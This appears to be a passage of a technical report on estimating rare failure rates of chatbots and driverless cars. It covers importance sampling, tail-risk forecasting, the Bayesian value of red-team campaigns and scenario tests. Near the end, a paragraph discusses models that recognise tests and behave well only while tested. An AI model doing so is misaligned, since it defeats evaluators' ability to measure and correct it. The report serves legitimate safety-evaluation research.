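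The number of stored prompts limits what replay can show, since replaying the same prompt again adds no new requests. But replay helps when developers replace a model before a rare context has built up enough data. The new model can answer the old prompts, so developers can combine prompts collected under several earlier models. However, recent prompts seem to give better forecasts, while a rare context may need prompts from many months.

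The graders also have to be accurate in each context. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000 and a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, about ten of every eleven flags would be false. Such errors can be concentrated in one context. In a hard-prompt test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a poor score for hate to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. Graders can also miss failures. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% of the cases staff had labelled serious, but only 69% of the borderline ones.

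When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. It has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on internal coding sessions. To trust a forecast for a single context, a developer would also have to check it against conversations in that context after release. If the forecast failure rate for the rarest context were 1%, its 94 conversations in a sample of 700,000 would contain about one failure on average. A true rate of 3% would still produce one failure or none about a quarter of the time.

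## Sampling failure-prone cases to estimate rare failure rates

When failures are too rare to measure with random replays, developers can oversample the prompts likely to cause them, as Williams and colleagues suggested. Testers then weight each result to reflect how often that kind of prompt occurs in real use. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. The weights work like those used to reweight an old record, except that the testers choose the sample.

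Let P(z) be the share of real use that consists of case z, and Q(z) the probability that the testers draw it. Let f(z) be 1 if the system fails on z and 0 if it doesn't. After N tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of f(z_i) × P(z_i)/Q(z_i)

This is right on average. Each case comes up with probability Q(z), which cancels the Q(z) in its weight:

sum over z of Q(z) × f(z) × P(z)/Q(z) = sum over z of P(z) × f(z)

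The right-hand side is the true failure rate, so the estimator is unbiased. This requires only that Q(z) be above zero for every case that occurs in real use and can fail.

### A worked example

Suppose questions about combining two medicines make up 0.1% of a chatbot's use. The chatbot answers one in ten of them dangerously and never fails on anything else, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers can check 10,000 conversations. A simple random sample of that size would contain, on average, ten such questions and one failure. The standard error of the estimated failure rate would be as large as the rate, and 37% of such samples would contain no failures.

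Suppose the testers devote half of their conversations to these questions. Each of those conversations has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. The testers will see about 500 failures, which together count as one failure, so the estimate is still 1 in 10,000 on average. But its standard error is only 4.4% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 5.3 million conversations to be as precise.

That gain depends heavily on the chatbot not failing elsewhere. Suppose it also fails in one in 100,000 other conversations, so that about 9% of its failures don't involve medicines. Each of these other failures has a weight of 2 in the test, 1,000 times the weight of a failure about medicines, and only one campaign in 20 would include one. The standard error rises to 41% of the failure rate. The advantage over plain sampling falls from over 500-fold to about fivefold, and even the best split of the tests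 would raise it only to about ninefold.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of tests that fail and D measures how unevenly the sampler covers the different failures (it is the chi-square divergence, and it is zero when every failure has the same weight). In the first version of the example, r is 5% and D is zero, so the bracket equals 19. In the second version it is about 1,665, nearly all of it from D. A sampler that produces a lot of failures can therefore still give a poor estimate if it produces mostly one kind.

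### How the correction can fail

Testers who asked only about medicines would miss the other failures. They would report a rate of 1.0 in 10,000 with a narrow margin of error, when the true rate is 1.1 in 10,000. The gap is small here, but it could be very large if most failures were of the kind they missed, and they couldn't detect it from their results.

Sampling the other cases very rarely isn't much better. If only one test in 1,000 is an ordinary conversation, each ordinary conversation has a weight of about 1,000. In 9,999 campaigns out of 10,000, no ordinary conversation fails and the estimate is about 9% too low. In the remaining campaign, one failure raises the estimate to about 10%, or 900 times the true rate. The average over all the campaigns is correct, but a company will normally run only one.

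The testers also have to know the real frequencies. If they assume that questions about medicines are 0.1% of use when the true share is 0.3%, their estimate will be about a third of the true rate, however many tests they run. Some benchmarks skip the weighting. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software in simulation, for adding up failures in ordinary and critical test cases without explaining how the numbers of tests relate to real-world frequencies.

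If a campaign finds no failures, the bound that Bishop and Povyakalo derived for a changed usage mix applies. It equals 3 times the largest weight, divided by N. When half of the tests are about medicines, the largest weight is 2, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 6 in 10,000, twice the bound from plain sampling. The extra tests tighten the bound for medicine questions, but they tighten the bound on the overall rate only if the testers can justify assuming that failures are concentrated among those questions.

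### Driverless cars in simulated traffic

Researchers on driverless cars took up importance sampling early, because Kalra and Paddock's billions of miles are too many even for most simulations. They first applied it to single manoeuvres, such as another car changing lanes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended the cross-entropy method, one way of building samplers, to sequences of decisions. In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a widely known version in *Nature* that used reinforcement learning to control the surrounding traffic.

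*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this line of work into a test that an outside assessor could run without knowing how the car's software works. The test uses a model of ordinary traffic built from recordings of human driving. In the simulation, the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often than the model predicts, and the assessor weights each crash to correct for the difference.

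The weights multiply over the course of a drive. Suppose a car in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the simulation raises this to 1 in 10. A crash after one such cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash, and a crash after two counts as a millionth. Changing the traffic at many moments in a long drive would make the weights extremely uneven, so the simulation has to change it only at selected moments.

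The resulting crash rate is unbiased for the simulated traffic. Whether it holds on real roads depends on the traffic model and the simulator. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model's drivers do, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half the true rate. If the model has no children who run into the road after a ball, the simulation can't show how the car responds to them. Liu and colleagues also measure only the behaviour of a car whose systems are otherwise working properly, so their estimate excludes crashes that happen because the sun blinds a camera.

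Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a simulation full of aggressive drivers might seldom reproduce the most common crashes. Their framework therefore adds a second test with set scenarios at several levels of risk, much like a human driving test. This second test shows whether the car passes each scenario but doesn't estimate a crash rate.

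A company with a long road record could check such a simulation against that record. Waymo, for example, has had enough front-to-rear injury crashes to compare the predicted rate with the real one. A close match would make the predictions for rarer crashes more believable, although the traffic model could still be wrong about those.

Failure-seeking simulation has since moved from academic driving models to commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain random simulation found none. Engineers can use these results to fix the failures, but estimating the crash rate also requires working out how often each failure would occur.

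### Finding the questions a model gets wrong

Testers can apply importance sampling to a language model's inputs or outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to inputs. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 10 million tests.

They used nine templates for school maths problems, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They had each model answer a question several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. To build the sampler, they used the cross-entropy method:

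1. Draw questions at random, with every value of each blank equally likely.
2. Keep the ones that the model gets wrong.
3. For each blank, work out how often each value appears among these failures, after weighting.
4. Shift the sampler a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix in some uniformly random questions so that no weight can become very large. If these are 10% of the final sample, no weight can exceed 10.

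An ideal sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to their real frequencies, so that every result had the same weight and the estimate had no error. Building it would require already knowing the failure rate. The cross-entropy method approximates the ideal sampler by reducing a standard measure of the mismatch between its own sampling distribution and the ideal one.

Sampling failure-prone cases works when failures are concentrated, as they often were in these tests. Kim and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, with low reasoning effort on a problem template about juggling balls. About 82% of its failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on another template came from recipes with one part water, where the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

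The largest reduction in testing was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. Most other reductions were between 1-fold and 17-fold. The 156-fold figure depends on taking the majority of 16 answers, which removes random slips and leaves systematic errors. With a majority of four answers on the same template, the reduction was 1.3-fold or less. A chatbot usually answers only once, and Kim and colleagues say their method may be less effective in that case.

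Two other features limit how well these results apply to deployment. The weights correct the estimate back to a uniform mix of template values, but nobody knows how often real users ask about a particular value, such as two-sevenths of a number. The method also needs some failures to start from, and finding the first example of a rare and serious failure may be the hardest part. If the early rounds produce no failures, the sampler stays uniform. Kim and colleagues left out pairs of models and templates with too few failures to measure.

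### Rare answers to a fixed question

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one safe answer doesn't rule out a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% got at least one.

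To estimate the rate for one request without so many answers, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then gets the weight

probability of this answer from the real model / probability of this answer from the altered copy

Anyone with access to the real model can calculate how often it would give any answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's words. Car testers have no comparable way to find real frequencies. Mixing the real model into the altered copy ensures that every answer the real model could give remains possible.

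Angell and colleagues report that they estimated failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and that their estimates agreed with plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they checked the estimates against only 10,000 plain samples per request. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a check of that size finds one failure on average, and a single failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40 times lower to nearly 6 times higher. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for rates of 1 in 1,000 or more, but weak evidence for much rarer failures.

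The most important result for dividing a record by context is that rewording a request can greatly change its estimated rate of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at drawing harmful answers. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling broadly confirmed the high rates. It couldn't confirm rates as low as 1 in a million, and some of those estimates may be low only because 1,000 samples missed the most likely harmful answers.

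A context's failure rate is the average over the many wordings it contains. If 24 wordings each had a risk of 1 in a million and the 25th had a risk of 19%, the average would be 0.76%, almost all of it from the 25th, so even a very precise estimate for any of the other 24 would not help estimate the context's failure rate.

### Where the estimates collapse

Several papers later in 2026 tested such estimates against more reliable reference rates. The clearest failures are in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), which measured how often a model trained to write secure code still writes insecure code. For one programming task, direct counting gave a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, while two importance-sampling estimates were 77 and 62 times too low. The altered model's failures included none of the insecure programs that the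 real model wrote. Even the upper end of the 95% interval around the first estimate was 50 times too low. On another task, a single failure with a large weight made one estimate 11 times too high.

Reichherzer and colleagues prefer to extrapolate from a version of the model that fails often. They measure its failure rate, work out from the sampled failures how fast the logarithm of the rate is changing, and follow that trend back to the real model. This put 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three of the direct counts. But the trend may bend between the altered model and the real one, and the worst estimates were about 8 times too low and 5 times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate when the altered model reproduced at least 90% of the real failures. But an assessor can learn this percentage only from the direct counts that importance sampling is meant to replace.

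Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size, which falls when a few results have very large weights, can't prove that a sampler covers every kind of failure. The weights of the failures in the sample may be nearly equal while another kind of failure, with a huge weight, hasn't appeared. In the example with the medicines, 9,999 of the 10,000 campaigns would look perfect by this measure.

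Their own method trains a separate copy of the model as the sampler. They tested it on an artificial event, whether a chosen word fragment appears in the output, because they could then calculate reliable reference rates down to 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from the trained copy usually gave the rate to within a factor of about 15. That is close for events so rare, but the models were small and the outputs were at most 50 tokens long. The method saved fewer samples when an event could happen in more ways. It needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling when the output had to contain three chosen tokens in a fixed order, but at most 196 times fewer when any order would do, and harmful advice can take far more forms than that.

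Sampling over inputs can also fail. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the output, so it returned an estimate of zero. A method that works on the model's internal state avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system may reasonably prefer the overestimate.

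*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need an altered model. The real model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method copies the partial answers that seem likely to end in a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. On a story prompt with a failure rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version had about half the variance of plain sampling with the same budget, while Angell and colleagues' method did slightly worse than plain sampling. The estimate from a single run could still easily be wrong by more than the failure rate itself.

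The new method's advantage was clearer when the definition of failure changed. After generating samples for one definition of toxic text, the researchers widened the definition until the true rate was over six times higher. Estimates that reused samples from altered models were about 60% too low, because those samples were concentrated on the original kind of failure. The new method's errors stayed between 1% and 14%. A company that relied on altered models would have to build new ones whenever it revised its safety rules in this way, or accept estimates that are too low.

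### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test of 1,000 queries probably won't include the worst query among the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad that query will be. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

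Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of queries grows tenfold. Continuing the pattern gives 6.1 for one query in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to risks of 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could forecast these risks without having observed any harmful answers.

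Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested for this kind of forecast, the figure was 72%. Some misses were very large, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

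For most of the misuse tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways to say the same thing. In a smaller experiment that looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. A language model generated all the queries, and none of the forecasts of the worst query went beyond 90,000 queries, a tiny part of a popular chatbot's daily use.

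Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and future queries come from the same mix. If all the riskiest queries come from one context and that context's share of queries grows tenfold, a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain as many of them as a deployment of a million did before. In the example above, the worst risk would rise from 1.7% to 6.5%. The risk from a context missing from the test could be higher by any amount. Jones and colleagues add that people who want harmful answers may change their questions in response to the model.

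Angell and colleagues later combined this kind of forecast with importance sampling, which takes less computation to estimate p for any harmful answer. They pooled 7,725 reworded requests, used 30% of them to predict the highest risk in the rest, and found close agreement. But they divided the requests at random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would probably be harder.

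### One sampler or many

Angell and colleagues used a single altered copy of the model for all 313 requests, after choosing its settings on a tenth of them. This seems to work when the failures are similar, as they are when a model complies with requests it normally refuses. Kim and colleagues fitted a new sampler for every model and template. Their results show that models fail on different questions, so a sampler that has learned to generate questions about two-sevenths is useless for a model that confuses cups and teaspoons. Yang and colleagues' method also needs a new sampler for every event, trained on 38,400 outputs. Training one for each of the 1,000 contexts in the chatbot example would take about 38 million outputs.

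A sampler shared across contexts can also provide little evidence about rare ones, because the ideal sampler for the overall failure rate draws failures in proportion to how often they happen in deployment. If the rarest context has 0.013% of use and a typical failure rate, it will supply about one of every 7,500 failures in the sample. The closer a sampler is to this ideal, the more closely its results reproduce the original record's thin coverage of rare contexts.

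A developer can avoid this by first fixing the number of tests in each context, then using a failure-seeking sampler within each one. Every context could start with the same sampler, plus some random prompts to catch failures the sampler doesn't produce. A context would need its own sampler only if those random prompts revealed a different kind of failure.

The weights within a context still have to come from real use. The rarest context has about 4,000 conversations on record. If four of them ask about a dangerous combination of medicines, the true share of such questions could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.26%. Even if testers measured the failure rate on those questions exactly, the questions' contribution to the context's failure rate would remain uncertain by a factor of nine.

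## What stress tests add to a thin record

A model may be retired before it has built up enough of a record in a rare context. In a stress test, testers look for conditions in which a system is likely to fail. They can write a thousand prompts for a rare context in a few days and make them as hard as they like. Supporters argue that stress tests help most in contexts with little deployment data, where ordinary use may take months to produce a difficult case that a tester could think of in an afternoon.

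Suppose testers try 200 ways to get a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose to a thirteen-year-old. If one works and they can reproduce it, the failure exists, even if it never appeared in the deployment record. If none works, the chatbot withstands those 200 attempts. As with importance sampling, testers can estimate a failure rate from either result only if they know how often real thirteen-year-olds write anything similar.

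### How much a clean result should change belief

Passing should still make people more confident. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out by how much. Let q₁ be the chance that one test finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptably safe system, which may also fail occasionally. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes n of them with probability (1 − q₁)^n and a safe one with probability (1 − q₀)^n. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

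[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio of 0.1 is a tenfold change in favour of safety.

For ordinary test prompts, q₁ and q₀ are the two failure rates. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, then 520 clean answers give a ratio of (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. That would lower a 50% prior probability that the model is unsafe only to 44%. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, about 460 clean answers reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten.

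| Failure rates, unsafe and safe | Prompts for a twofold change | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How much the odds that a model is safe must rise before an assessor approves release depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, release makes sense only after the odds of safety rise a hundredfold.

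These numbers are large partly because the two rates differ by only a factor of two. If the safe model never failed, a tenfold change at 1 in 1,000 would take about 2,300 prompts instead of 4,602. But 520 prompts would still give a ratio of only 0.59.

A failure can also count in favour of safety. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 200, then in 520 prompts the unsafe model would fail about five times and the safe one two or three times, so seeing exactly one failure shifts the odds nearly sevenfold towards the safe model. But if testers can reproduce that failure, it proves that the model can give the harmful answer, and someone who needs that never to happen should count it as evidence against safety.

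A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers may learn much more than a fixed list of prompts would reveal. Suppose a campaign of such attacks finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean campaign, meaning one that finds no failure, then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine (0.1/0.9). Matching that would take roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on 1 in 2,000. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% to illustrate the formula, and they aren't measurements of any real procedure. If the campaign instead found a failure in 85% of safe models, even five clean campaigns would change the odds less than the single one above. Developers often report how many attacks succeed, but readers can't tell how strong the evidence from a clean result is without a figure for safe models.

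### Measuring the two chances

Kaur proposes measuring q₁ with a positive control, a model that definitely has the harmful capability. If testers run 20 campaigns against it and 18 succeed, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. With q₀ still at 10%, a clean campaign changes the odds ninefold if q₁ is 90%, but less than threefold if it is 68%.

Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt in response to the last answer. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different attacker who hasn't seen the earlier results.

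Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that is acceptably safe, and establishing that is the original problem. Where q₀ can't be estimated, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which makes the conclusion more cautious. A developer could also take two copies of a model, plant a flaw in one that appears only in a single rare context, and give testers both without telling them which is which. Their success on the flawed copy would estimate q₁ for that kind of flaw. Failures they found in the other copy would be harder to interpret, since they might be false alarms or previously unknown flaws.

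### Scenario tests for driverless cars

Vehicle engineers have more experience with this kind of test. They stage a dangerous situation, on a track or in simulation, and check whether the car avoids a crash.

Liu and colleagues designed a stress test to go with their crash-rate simulation. For each driving skill, such as responding to a car that cuts in, they grade the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They leave out trivial cases and unavoidable crashes, and sample the riskiest remaining cases most densely. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once. In simulation, Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, passed 6 of 14 skills. Liu and colleagues separately estimated that it crashes about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

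One of the skills it passed was responding to cut-ins, which was tested in 36 cases. Liu and colleagues designed the set for 95% confidence, but this assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Without that assumption, passing all 36 cases is compatible with a failure rate of 8%. Autoware collided in about 2.6% of its attempts at left turns across oncoming traffic, and a system with that failure rate would pass all 36 cases 39% of the time if they were independent.

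*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compared its cars with a model of an attentive driver before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The model driver is sober, always watches the danger, and reacts as quickly as real drivers do when they are looking. The comparison uses whichever of braking, swerving left or swerving right turns out best for the model driver. This is a demanding standard, since real drivers sometimes look away, and they have to choose one manoeuvre.

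The test had over 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict and required its software to have no more collisions, and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury, than the model driver in each group. The software met this standard. Because each group was judged separately, good results with cars could not make up for bad ones with cyclists, though the software could still do worse than the model driver in individual scenarios.

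Kusano and colleagues don't weight the scenarios by how often they happen, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate. They also favour scenarios that a slower driver would fail and a quicker one would pass, because the others can't separate good driving from bad. This is sensible for comparing drivers, but it makes the mix of scenarios even less like ordinary driving.

Simulated results also have to match real ones. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with dummies, and it expects at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation. In its invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%). These results don't give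 95% confidence that the true rates are within two percentage points of each other. This check is weak for very rare failures, because a small road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that misses them would then match it perfectly.

### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring their vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March that they rely more on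 the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This seems to leave manufacturers and approval authorities to decide how many tests are needed for a context with little deployment data.

An earlier UN regulation comes closer to Waymo's comparison by requiring a car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the manufacturer then has to show which collisions those are, for example by working out what a human driver could have handled safely.

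The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, covers scenarios involving ordinary traffic, rare critical conditions and component failures. Under its original text, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This standard concerns average risk, and the scenarios add evidence about particular conditions. China's representative said in January that the country's national rules build on the UN draft and add more detail. In October, the US regulator, NHTSA, sent the UN group a list of possible chapters, including ones on driving skills and testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

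### Asking the same question a hundred times

A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, so testers have to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Testers gave the model 328 harmful prompts and took five answers to each. Four prompts produced at least one bad answer, but the report doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640. Predicting harm requires that number, because users receive answers.

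In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows a method from electronics, where engineers use heat and vibration to expose faults sooner. Here the stress comes from repeating prompts and raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk. The models answered each prompt 3 times in a conventional test, then 100 times at zero temperature, 50 at a middle setting and 20 at a high one. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

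If a prompt draws a bad answer 2% of the time, three tries have a 6% chance of producing at least one bad answer, and 100 tries have an 87% chance. In the repeated test, Gemma 3N E4B gave unacceptable answers 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 7.8%, although they scored nearly the same in the conventional test (0.978 and 0.989 out of 1).

Broadwater attributes the difference to the greater number of answers, but that can't fully explain it, because more answers make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Applying the conventional test's scoring rule to the repeated answers gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, which are too far below the original scores to be due to chance. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the scores were calculated.

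The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma gave harmful answers about four times as often as GPT-OSS. The ratio rises to 11 if failures also include answers that avoided the request without clearly refusing it, and falls to 2.5 if incoherent answers count too. Raising the temperature didn't always make the test harder, since GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by 100,000 to predict about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That would be right only if every query were like the test prompts. If only 1 in 1,000 were, those 100 queries would produce about 20 failures. As with repeated runs of an agent's tasks, collecting more answers to the same prompts can't replace testing more prompts. Even if all 500 answers in one category were safe, they would cover only five prompts, and up to 45% of the other prompts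 in that category could still produce a failure.

### Dividing a fixed number of tests

A developer with a limited budget has to choose which contexts to test. The best way to divide the testing depends on how much use each context gets, how bad a failure there would be, and how much failure-free use it already has.

Let p_i be the share of future use in context i, s_i a score for the severity of a failure there, and n_i the number of clean conversations so far. The developer adds m_i tests that resemble real use in that context, and these are also clean. By the same reasoning as Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a changed usage mix, the highest average harm per conversation compatible with the record is

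3 × the largest p_i s_i/(n_i + m_i)

The next test should therefore go wherever that fraction is largest. The table applies this to a chatbot with 100,000 clean conversations and a budget of 25,000 tests. The severity scores are invented.

| Context | Share of use | Severity | Clean so far | Tests divided by use | Divided equally | Divided by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 89% | 1 | 89,000 | 22,250 | 8,333 | 0 |
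| Adults asking about medicines | 10% | 20 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 8,333 | 14,000 |
| Minors asking about medicines | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 250 | 8,333 | 11,000 |
| Highest harm per 10,000 conversations | | | 30 | 24 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Dividing the tests in proportion to use hardly helps, because the context with minors gets only 250 tests. Dividing them equally works almost as well as using the formula, which is reassuring because nobody can score severity exactly. If a failure with a minor scored 1,000 instead of 100, the formula would give that context the whole budget.

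If every failure were equally severe and the usage mix stayed the same, the fraction would be equal in all three contexts, and a thin record would not justify extra tests for the claim about the average. Only a more severe harm, an expected rise in use, or a claim about that context alone would justify them. To claim at most 1 failure in 10,000 for minors, the developer would need 30,000 conversations with them without a failure, which is 29,000 more than it has. This exceeds the budget, so the developer would have to pay for more tests, make a weaker claim, or keep minors from using the chatbot for medicines.

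Tests meant to find and fix faults require a different calculation. Zhao and colleagues compare random testing with dividing tests equally among K contexts when a single fault lies within one context. Equal division is more likely to find the fault if that context's share of use is well below 1/K, and less likely if the share is well above 1/K.

Suppose the chatbot is used in 1,000 contexts, the busiest with 13.4% of use and the rarest with 0.013%, and is given 10,000 tests. If it fails a tenth of the time in the rarest context, dividing the tests equally among contexts has a 65% chance of finding the fault, compared with 13% for tests drawn at random from use. If it fails 1% of the time in the busiest context, random tests will almost certainly find the fault, while equal division has only a 10% chance. The fault in the busiest context causes 100 times as many failures in use as the one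 in the rarest. Zhao and colleagues warn that searching for unusual faults can leave safety almost unchanged, and cite a study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

### Flaws that stay hidden from testers

Salako and Zhao's warning about correlated tests applies here too, since many clean campaigns may share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unsafe model's flaw is of a kind that these testers would never look for, and that otherwise each campaign finds it 90% of the time. If w is that 5%, the ratio becomes

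[w + (1 − w)(1 − q₁)^n]/(1 − q₀)^n

With q₀ at 10%, five clean campaigns change the odds about 12-fold. Kaur's formula, which treats the campaigns as independent, gives a 59,000-fold change. The ratio can never fall below w, so no number of campaigns of the same kind can change the odds by more than a factor of 20.

A model that recognises tests creates the same problem. If an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout a campaign, one clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.61 instead of 0.11. Kaur adds that the positive control may not reveal this, because the control model might not hide its behaviour even if the model under test does. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests but seldom labelled replayed conversations as tests, so testers could add hard questions to replayed conversations. They would have to check that the added questions didn't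 make the model recognise the test.

Testers can reduce blind spots by letting some situations arise without a script. In the traffic simulation that Liu and colleagues used to estimate crash rates, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Nobody had listed this fault beforehand, and Autoware's developers then fixed it.

Waymo has measured how incomplete its scenario list was. When it prepared for San Francisco, it started with scenarios from suburban Chandler, then looked for differences in its driving data. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so it added cases in which someone steps out of a crowd. It then reviewed 419 test-drive events in which a safety driver had taken over. In simulations without the takeover, another road user did something surprising and the car crashed. The list had no scenario for 106 of these events, or 25%.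 Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios for these gaps, which it found only because its cars had already driven in the city.

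## Whether failures gather in particular contexts

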